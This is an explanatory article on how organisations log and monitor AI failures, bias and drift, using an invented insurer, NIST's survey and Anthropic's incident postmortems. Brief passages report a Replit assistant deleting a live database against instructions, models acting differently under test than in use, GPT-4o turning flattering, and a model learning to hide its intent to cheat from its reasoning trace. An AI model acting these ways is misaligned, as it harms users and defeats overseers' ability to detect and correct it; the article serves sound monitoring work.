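# How organisations log and monitor AI failures, bias and drift across teams

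## What are logging and monitoring, and what can go wrong with an AI system in use?

Logging is the automatic recording of what a computer system receives, does and returns. Monitoring is the repeated examination of those records and other evidence, such as complaints, to find out whether the system still works as it should. Both are older than modern AI. Operators of websites and payment networks have long tracked whether a service is up, how quickly it responds and how often it returns an error code. In AI, "monitoring" has a broad meaning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any measurement taken once a system is at least partly in use.

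AI systems can fail while passing all the older checks. Suppose a language model (a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to requests) invents a clause in an insurance policy. The answer still arrives on time, in good grammar and without an error code. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, call these silent failures, in which the software raises no error and the users bear the consequences.

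Both the provider and the deployer of an AI system can catch these problems. The provider builds the system or model and supplies it to others, and the deployer uses it in its own work. When a hospital buys a note-taking tool, for example, the hospital is the deployer and the company that sells the tool is the provider. Each has only part of the information, since the provider knows when the model changes and the deployer knows what its staff did with the output.

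### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Providers test models before releasing them, and careful deployers test them again before buying. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks to which the testers already know the answers. A good score is evidence of how the model performs on those tasks in that set-up, but everyday use differs from the test in several ways.

The same request can produce different outputs. This is partly deliberate, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Outputs can still vary when the "temperature" is set to zero, which makes the program take the most probable piece every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how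 many other customers are sending requests at the time. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and because computers round as they add, the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Most such differences are far smaller, but one can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

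*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark study of cultural values in language models, reports that a laboratory got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero. When its engineers switched to calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. A deployer that rents a model over the internet can seldom insist on that fix, so a member of staff who repeats a failed request and gets a good answer has not shown that the failure never happened.

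Two AI systems can succeed equally often but differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose both succeed in 90% of attempts, but the first always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, while the second fails one time in ten at every task. An organisation can learn to send the first system's hard tasks to people, but it can't do this with the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first system therefore scores 1 and the second 0.64.

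Consistency in this sense is one part of what they call reliability. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models are older than the ones on sale in December 2026, so the gap between capability and reliability may now be larger or smaller.

Real users also send inputs that no tester wrote. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom had one of the models to help them. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group, most of whom relied on web searches or their own knowledge, did better than the people who used models. Part of the explanation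 is that users left out information the model needed, which happened in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better follow-up questions, but a test made of complete, clear case descriptions would still not show how a model performs when users leave out details or word them differently.

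The setting in which people use a system can also change. Staff may take a summariser that the company bought for internal memos and use it on letters to customers. Engineers may take a model that used to answer single questions and put it inside an agent, which is software that lets the model take many steps and operate other programs. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), tests of a model on its own give a wrong picture of its safety inside an agent. The same study found that a model's measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers, and that results from one format alone were not enough to predict the size of the gap.

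Some models behave differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that models have become more likely to distinguish between the two, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about agents, but it cites Rabanser and colleagues and adds no separate evidence.

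Tests before release remain worth doing. Among other things they supply the baseline against which an organisation can judge later behaviour.

### Logs, traces, incidents and near misses

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned. The software writes one for every run, whether or not anything went wrong. One task often leaves entries in several places. For example, an assistant that drafts a reply to a customer may look up the contract in a database, send the text to a model, pass the answer through a filter and store the result, and each component writes its own entry. A trace is the linked set of entries for one task. Without the link, an investigator has four entries and no proof that they concern the same customer. Both terms come from software engineering. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction to a widely used set of tools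 for producing such records, defines a log as a timestamped message and a trace as the path of a single request through several services.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If a permission check had blocked the deletion, this would have been a near miss, because the assistant would have had the same fault but no data would have been lost. An incident record is the account people write after an incident or near miss, covering its cause, severity and remedy. It should point to the logs, because nobody can check the account without them.

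Definitions of an AI "incident" vary widely. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred, while California's law on frontier models includes one kind of deceptive behaviour by a model even where nobody has been injured. Incident counts based on different definitions are therefore not comparable.

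### One-off errors, bias and drift

A one-off error is a wrong output that belongs to no pattern. In one conversation that Bean and colleagues collected, a model advised a participant in a British study to call the Australian emergency number. If nothing similar turns up elsewhere, correcting the answer is enough.

Bias is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people that the task does not justify. For example, a model might wrongly recommend refusal for 1% of valid claims from native speakers and 3% of valid claims from people who write in a second language. Each wrong refusal looks like a one-off error when read alone, so the bias can be found only by comparing error rates between the two groups.

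Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by public agencies, gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may do poorly on claims that involve long COVID. A system's behaviour can also drift because a provider changes the model without telling its customers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes developers who noticed in March 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 followed instructions differently, although no update had been announced. Posts on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

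To tell whether an output is wrong, someone needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. This is easy to establish for a spelling checker. For a decision on an insurance claim, it may emerge only when the customer appeals months later, and a customer who accepts a wrong refusal never supplies it. Rao and colleagues quote a description of ground truth in live systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Some methods can detect drift without ground truth, but their results are less certain.

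Many organisations use an automated grader, a program (usually a language model) that judges another system's outputs. A grader can read every output, which no human team could do, but it makes errors of its own. Somebody must therefore check its verdicts against human ones, and participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on were still asking how to combine automated and human judgements. People also detect failures themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which human reports, rather than automated monitors, accounted for 38.3% of the incidents, though the analysis could only include failures that somebody eventually noticed.

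### What NIST learned from practitioners

The broadest official survey of the subject is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. (An appendix gives the number of participants as more than 250, but its figures for the three meetings add up to 216.) The Center's staff also reviewed 87 papers that described real cases of monitoring or proposed ways to measure systems in use. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

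The result is six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column of the table gives examples for a system that drafts decisions on insurance claims. These examples do not come from NIST.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of drafts that apply the policy correctly |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages, slow responses, missing log entries |
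| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Time that staff spend on a draft before they approve it |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Claim documents with hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Letters without a notice that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on who can obtain insurance in a region |

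Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and failures, drift and bias are spread across several of them. Drift is under functionality, while the difficulty of collecting logs from scattered systems is under operations. Bias has no category of its own, and the workshop question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others is under large-scale impacts. An organisation that gave each category to a separate department could easily fail to connect a rise in complaints from one group with a change in the model.

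Participants agreed that monitoring is necessary, but best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still "nascent". They said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do after finding an anomaly. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the study, describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". The study is limited to what practitioners and authors considered difficult in the first half of 2025, and it did not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it.

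Later evidence supports this. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in November 2026, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report an evaluation done offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report testing in live production. Companies may have run trials that they never published, and 39 of the 94 sources are websites for tools, where one would not expect a careful trial. Still, buyers will often find no public proof that a given monitor catches real failures.

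### An invented insurer

The following example uses an invented insurer and simple, invented figures to illustrate the problem of separate teams.

The company has 20 claims teams, which all use the same model from the same provider. Each team has the model draft 100 decisions a week on whether to pay a claim. A draft counts as an error if it would refuse a claim the policy covers or pay one it excludes, whether or not anybody notices. The usual error rate is 1%, or about 20 of the company's 2,000 drafts a week.

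Each team keeps its own records and sees, on average, one wrong draft a week. Staff have learned to expect none in some weeks and two or three in others. A team cannot tell from its own records whether this week's wrong draft was a chance error or one of 20 caused by the same fault and spread evenly across the building.

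## Why do separate teams miss errors they have in common?

Suppose the insurer's provider releases a model update that doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%. Each team now gets two wrong drafts a week on average instead of one, and the company gets 40 instead of 20. Assume for now that staff find every wrong draft.

### Counts too small to stand out

When errors are rare and unrelated to one another, the number in a week roughly follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k errors is

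P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of one, a team sees no errors in about 37% of weeks, one in 37% and two in 18%. Two wrong drafts are therefore no reason for alarm, although two is what the faulty model produces in an average week. An alarm at three would go off in 8% of normal weeks, and with 20 teams that means more than one false alarm every week. So let each team wait until it has five. The chance of five or more is one minus the chance of zero to four:

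Normal week (λ = 1): 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

After the update (λ = 2): 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) ≈ 5.3%

At that rate, a team takes 19 weeks on average to notice. If someone instead adds up the records of all 20 teams and raises an alarm at 32 errors, the same formula gives the bottom row of the table, with λ = 20 for a normal week and λ = 40 after the update.

| Who counts | Normal average | Alarm at | False alarm in a normal week | Alarm in a week after the update |
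|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 1 | 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| At least one of 20 separate teams | 1 each | 5 | 7% | 66% |
| All teams pooled | 20 | 32 | 0.8% | 91% |

Pooling the teams' counts works because chance variation grows more slowly than the counts do. In a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation, which measures that variation, is the square root of the average. The update adds one error to a team's weekly count, which normally varies by about one, but it adds 20 to the company's weekly total, which normally varies by about 4.5. A team could detect the increase just as clearly by adding up 20 weeks of its own records, but by then the update would have caused about 400 extra wrong drafts across the company.

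The 66% in the middle row is the chance that at least one of the 20 teams raises the alarm, or 1 − (1 − 0.053)^20. Separate alarms are a poor substitute for pooling because they can lead managers to the wrong cause. The most likely outcome, at 38%, is that exactly one team raises the alarm. Its manager sees that the other 19 teams have nothing to report and looks for a local cause, such as a new employee or an odd batch of claims. The following week, that team has only a 5% chance of reaching five again, so whatever the manager changed will seem to have worked.

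The 91% figure holds only if staff find every error. If they found only half, the normal total would be 10 and the total after the faulty update would be 20. An alarm set at 19 would keep false alarms below 1% but would catch the update in only 62% of weeks. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated. If one badly scanned form can spoil six drafts at once, normal totals will vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, and false alarms will be more frequent. It is therefore safer to set the threshold from the company's own past weeks.

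### When the pooled total misleads

Teams do different work. Suppose half of the 2,000 weekly drafts concern simple claims and have an error rate of 0.5%, while the other half concern complex claims and have an error rate of 1.5%. The normal total is still 20 errors a week. After a storm, 1,800 of the drafts concern complex claims, and the expected total rises to 28 although the model has not changed. The chance of a false alarm rises from 0.8% to about 25%.

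A shift in the other direction can hide a real fault. Suppose the update doubles the error rate on complex claims to 3%, in a quiet week when only 400 drafts are complex. The simple claims produce eight errors and the complex ones 12, for a total of 20. Teams can avoid this problem by working out the expected total from the actual mix of claims and keeping a separate count for each type.

Some faults affect only one team. If a faulty template raises one team's average from one error to six, that team has a 71% chance of reaching its own alarm level, while the pooled count has about a 10% chance of reaching its alarm level of 32. Organisations should therefore monitor the pooled count in addition to each team's own.

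Pooling has misled people in practice too. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Over all positions together, the vendor's algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths at which US guidance begins to suspect discrimination. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.62% of positions fell below four-fifths for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. (Comparisons between groups have further pitfalls, which belong with the methods for finding bias.)

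### One cause under many names

Errors can be added up across teams only if the teams record them in the same way. Suppose the insurer's updated model has begun to overlook policy amendments. The motor team sees valid windscreen claims refused and files them as "wrong refusal, severity 3 of 5". The home team sees payments for flood damage that an amendment excluded and files them as "overpayment, low". The travel team gets angry letters about cancelled trips and closes the cases as complaints. A search under any one of these headings would find only a fraction of the problem. The cases could be connected if each team also logged the model version and the documents the model had read.

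Public incident records have the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for AI incidents and noted that some existing schemes sort them by the cause of the failure and others by the resulting harm. Sorting by harm would put the insurer's wrong refusals and its overpayments in different categories, even though they have the same cause. The AI Incident Database offers several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the motor team writes one record per fault and the home team writes one per claim, their combined total is not a count of either faults or claims.

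Severity scales determine which cases people outside the team see. If the insurer's teams forwarded only "high" cases to a central office, and each team rated its two wrong drafts by the minor harm those two caused, the office would receive none of them.

### Records that the company does not have

Some AI use leaves no company log. Rao and colleagues report that employees who have approved tools may still send some queries to AI services through personal accounts, and that monitoring is hard when a company doesn't know who uses which system, including on personal devices. Their workshops produced no figure for how common personal-account use is, and a company can't get one from its own logs. Network records and anonymous surveys would give a rough idea, but network records miss private phones, and some staff will not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously.

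Unapproved AI use can mislead investigators as well as lower the error count. If an employee writes a letter with a personal chatbot and the letter is wrong, the customer may complain. The investigator then finds no entry for the letter, cannot tell which model wrote it, and may blame the company's own system. The official error count may also fall when the approved tool gets worse, if staff quietly switch to something else.

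Other records exist but belong to the provider, which may have had similar complaints from other customers. Participants in the NIST workshops spoke of an "information asymmetry", and part of the reason is legal. Activity logs may contain personal data that a deployer cannot share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Rao and colleagues also cite weak incentives to disclose failures, because an organisation that does so bears the embarrassment and legal risk while others get most of the benefit.

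*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the extreme case a "population-scale monitoring gap". An organisation may see everything its own AI agents do and still miss a pattern that arises between its agents and those of other companies. As a control, the paper proposes an agreement that obliges all participants to share incident reports. Without one, each company may have to discover the failure for itself when it reaches its own systems.

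### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

A provider can miss a shared cause even when it holds all the relevant records itself. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers to some users. The company runs the same models on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the faults had different effects across these platforms.

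| Fault | What users saw | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers, often several in a row | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers favoured unlikely words | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | No effect | No effect |
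| From 25 or 26 August, new code exposed a fault that could discard the likeliest next word | Poor answers that came and went for the same prompt | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No effect | No effect |

The routing fault shows how a low average can hide a bad experience for some users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too. That user would have found Claude badly broken while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

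Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual complaints until late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody linked the increase to the change. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began, and finished extending the fix to every platform on 18 September.

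Before each release, the company ran benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can end well even though one step went wrong. The benchmark results were also noisy, and the staff had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. Privacy rules limit when and how engineers may open users' conversations, especially those the user has not submitted as feedback, so the people looking for the fault often could not read the answers that showed it. It's hard to call these rules a mistake, since few customers would want them dropped.

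The faults also came to light bit by bit. Willison's blog post from the time, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice about a problem that affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, on dates that match those of the incorrect server setting. Willison thought the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse so often turn out to be unfounded. Providers may be slow to believe such complaints for the same reason. As late as 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

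Afterwards, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, use tests that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the calculation behind the third fault with an exact one.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every step once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

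Staff could not reproduce the reported problems at first. Many used an internal version of the product, and an unrelated display change hid the deletion bug in most sessions. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when the company later ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the same version as customers and to introduce risky changes gradually. The new accident suggests that the 2025 measures were too narrow. It does not prove that they failed, because they concerned the servers and these faults were in the product built on top of them.

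LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that one customer, Laurenzo, pooled and analysed 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls (the steps in which the model operates another program). She concluded that Claude had stopped reading files before it edited them, which is far more specific than a complaint that the tool feels worse. Fortune (2026) reports that other users cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt the company had denied a problem they could plainly see.

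People often notice failures that monitors miss. *Evaluation Blindness*, the source of the earlier example of an unannounced change to GPT-4, reports that 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents set off no monitoring alert. People found those 19 through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Public incidents are not a random sample, so the share among all failures could be higher or lower.

### Do models from different providers fail separately?

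Giving teams models from different companies would have helped against Anthropic's routing error, but it helps less against mistakes that the models have in common.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They proved that the overall quality of decisions can fall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each user alone. This matters in practice because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education.

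*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced "outcome homogenisation", the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. The measure divides the share of people whom all systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their separate failure rates. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance. The researchers trained models for related tasks, such as predicting income and employment from census data, either on the same records or on different records from the same source. Training on the same records generally produced more overlap in failures, but average accuracy was almost the same, so accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference. Building on a shared large model had mixed effects. In the image experiments, failures overlapped most among models trained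 from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Commercial systems can also fail on the same inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared three companies' systems on each of 11 datasets. On one dataset of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. When one system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its gains were on items that both others got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its possible gains.

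Systems share some errors because the case is hard for any system, such as a mumbled word. Difficulty does not explain every shared error, since the systems also failed together on some pictures that human labellers found easy. Human experts share errors too, and two dermatologists who judged the same skin images had more overlap in their errors than two AI models did. Toups and colleagues add that often no single decision-maker can see the others' decisions or has a reason to act on them, which leaves it unclear who should pool the records.

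Among real applicants in the pymetrics data, the algorithms rejected 10% of those who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, chance alone would give about 3% and less than 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate and still found an excess at every number of applications. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which 108 large US firms received fictitious applications and rejections overlapped no more than chance would predict. The designers of that experiment deliberately made the fictitious applicants equally attractive, whereas real ones differ, which weakens the comparison. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's test results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone many times. The pymetrics figures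 also measure rejections, which are not necessarily errors.

For language models, the evidence comes mostly from exam-style questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some agreement above 33% is to be expected, however, because some wrong answers seem plausible to anyone.

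Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, address that objection by adjusting, on each question, for how often the other models chose the same wrong answer. They compared 38 models in 703 pairs on ten benchmarks. They estimated how similar two models are by how much a file compressor can shrink their combined writing, since shared patterns save space. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. A deployer that picks dissimilar models may therefore reduce the overlap by about half, but some of it remains.

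Software shows the same tendency. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote versions of a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages for which a correlation could be calculated, 81 had failures that coincided perfectly and 40 had no positive correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' tendency to make the same mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

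There is a serious argument that shared algorithms do less harm than all this implies. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if each firm must fill a vacancy, a firm whose favourite has gone elsewhere will hire the next person on the list. A shared ranking may then leave about as many people without work as different rankings would, though not the same people. Kim and colleagues found in a simulated job market that the applicants who were hired did better when all firms used one model, because favoured applicants could choose among several offers. The argument depends on a fixed number of places, so it does not apply to insurance claims, where an insurer that wrongly refuses one claim does not pay another instead.

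Automated monitoring can also miss errors that the grader shares with the model it checks. If the insurer's grader misreads amendments just as the drafting model does, the pooled error count will stay at 20 while the true number doubles. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. The insurer can check for shared errors using old claims whose correct outcome it knows. Suppose the drafting model gets 200 of 10,000 such claims wrong and the grader, working alone, gets 300 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about six claims, and the grader could catch the drafting model's other 194 errors. If both are wrong on 60 claims, the grader can catch at most 140.

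## What must a log contain for a failure to be traced?

A pooled count can show that the insurer's model has got worse, but finding out why requires looking at individual cases. In one of the windscreen claims that the updated model wrongly refused, the customer's policy excluded glass, but she had later bought an amendment covering it from 1 March. On 14 September 2026 the model drafted a refusal, a claims handler approved it and the letter went out. The customer appealed on 22 October, and a week later the company paid.

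The investigator starts with a claim number and a letter, and at least four explanations are possible. The policy search may have missed the amendment. The search may have found it, but the program that assembles the model's input may have cut it off for length. The model may have received the amendment but failed to use it. Or the model may have drafted an approval, which the handler changed to a refusal. Each problem needs a different repair, and a company that guesses wrong may spend months rebuilding the search when the fault is elsewhere.

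### From the letter back to the cause

The investigator uses the claim number to find a trace identifier, a code that every component copies into its log entries. This code links the entries from five steps: the claims database, the policy search, the model, a filter and the approval screen. Each step also has its own identifier and stores the identifier of the step that started it, so the investigator can put the steps in order even if two computers' clocks disagree.

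The search entry lists the amendment among its results, so the search worked. The log also needs the complete text sent to the model, because the search entry doesn't prove that the model received the amendment. In this case, the amendment is on page 31 of that text. A link to the document would be weaker evidence, because somebody may have edited the document since. The log should point to an archived copy and include its hash, a short code, computed from the text, that changes if the text does.

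The output entry contains the refusal and the reason given, that the policy excludes glass. The approval entry shows that the handler accepted it unchanged. So the fault lies with the model or its instructions, and the investigator needs to know which version of each was in use. Instructions alone can cause a public failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's Grok chatbot brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. A log of only the model's version would not have shown that change.

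The insurer's prompt dates from June, and the provider replaced the model on 7 September. The insurer can see the replacement in its log only because the log records the exact version that answered as well as the model name requested, which stayed the same. The exact version would not have revealed Anthropic's server faults of 2025. To trace faults like these, the insurer should also store the provider's request number, which the provider can use to look up the server.

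The dates suggest that the update may have caused the failure. To test this, the investigator sends the logged input to the old and new versions with the same settings. One attempt with each would prove little, because outputs vary. Suppose the old version makes no mistake in 20 attempts and the new one misses the amendment in 11 of 20. If both were equally likely to fail, all 11 failures would come from the new version in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The comparison is possible only while the provider still offers the old version.

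The appeals team adds the outcome of the customer's appeal to the trace as a new, dated entry and leaves the original entries unchanged, so that later readers can see what the company knew at the time. The company should mark a trace with no outcome as "unknown". If it counted the decision as correct, wrong refusals that customers accepted without appealing would raise the model's apparent accuracy.

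The table shows the finished record, with the five steps put together.

| Field | Entry for this claim | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Claim 48113, trace 7f3a, five linked steps | Which entries belong to this claim |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | What had changed shortly before |
| Model | Name requested, version of 7 September, provider's request number | Whether the update is a suspect |
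| Prompt | Version 12, from June | Whether the insurer's own instructions had changed |
| Settings | Temperature 0, maximum length, standard reasoning | Whether a repeat test uses the same conditions |
| Input | Full text as sent, 34 pages | Whether the model received the amendment |
| Retrieved documents | Policy wording and amendment, each with version and hash | Whether the search found the right text |
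| Tool calls | One policy search, two results, no error | Whether another system failed first |
| Output | Refusal, "policy excludes glass" | What the model got wrong |
| Human decision | Handler 27 accepted it unchanged after 40 seconds | Whether the handler introduced the error |
| Outcome | Added 29 October: wrong refusal, paid on appeal | That there was an error at all |

### What agents add

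The drafting system goes through the same five steps for every claim, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and some of them change things outside the company. Suppose the insurer lets an agent settle windscreen claims under £1,000. The agent has a second agent (a sub-agent) check the repair price on a garage's website and then instructs the bank's payment service, but one customer receives £640 twice.

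If the log has only the agent's last message, "claim settled", the investigator cannot trace the failure any further. If it has every tool call, the investigator can see that the first payment request returned a time-out error and that the agent then sent a second request. They still need to know whether the first payment had already gone through when the agent sent the second request. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend storing the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, along with any errors, the agent's instructions for using the tool and how the agent got access to it.

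The agent may have used a handler's login, in which case the bank's records would list the handler as having made both payments. The insurer's log should therefore name the agent, the account it used, the person who authorised it and the limits on what it could do. It should also contain the messages between the two agents, because if the main agent passed on the wrong car model, the price check could go wrong even though the sub-agent followed its instructions correctly.

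Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups, drawing on methods that aviation and other safety-critical fields use for human error. System factors come from how the agent was built, including its training data, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request, a web page with false information or a temporarily unavailable tool. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The researchers use this term to describe behaviour, without claiming that agents think as people do.

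The double payment could involve all three. The bank's service may have returned a misleading error, the agent may have failed to check the account before it tried again, and the scaffolding may have lacked a rule against paying the same claim twice. An investigator who blames only the agent will miss possible repairs to the bank's service and the scaffolding.

The groups also help a company decide what to store, because most kinds of record are relevant to only one of them. According to Ezell and colleagues, user prompts and outside information such as web pages help to identify contextual causes, while the scaffolding's logs and the provider's change logs help to identify system causes. The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as times and identifiers can help with all three groups. The system's exact configuration and access to the system itself can too, though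 investigators need these mainly to re-create the incident. Change logs need to cover every change, including those that look harmless. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem.

A reasoning trace is the text in which some models work through a task before they answer. It can contain a false assumption or even an explicit plan to cheat, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intention to cheat. A trace that mentions the amendment would be good evidence that the model had noticed it, but the absence of any mention would be weaker evidence that it had not.

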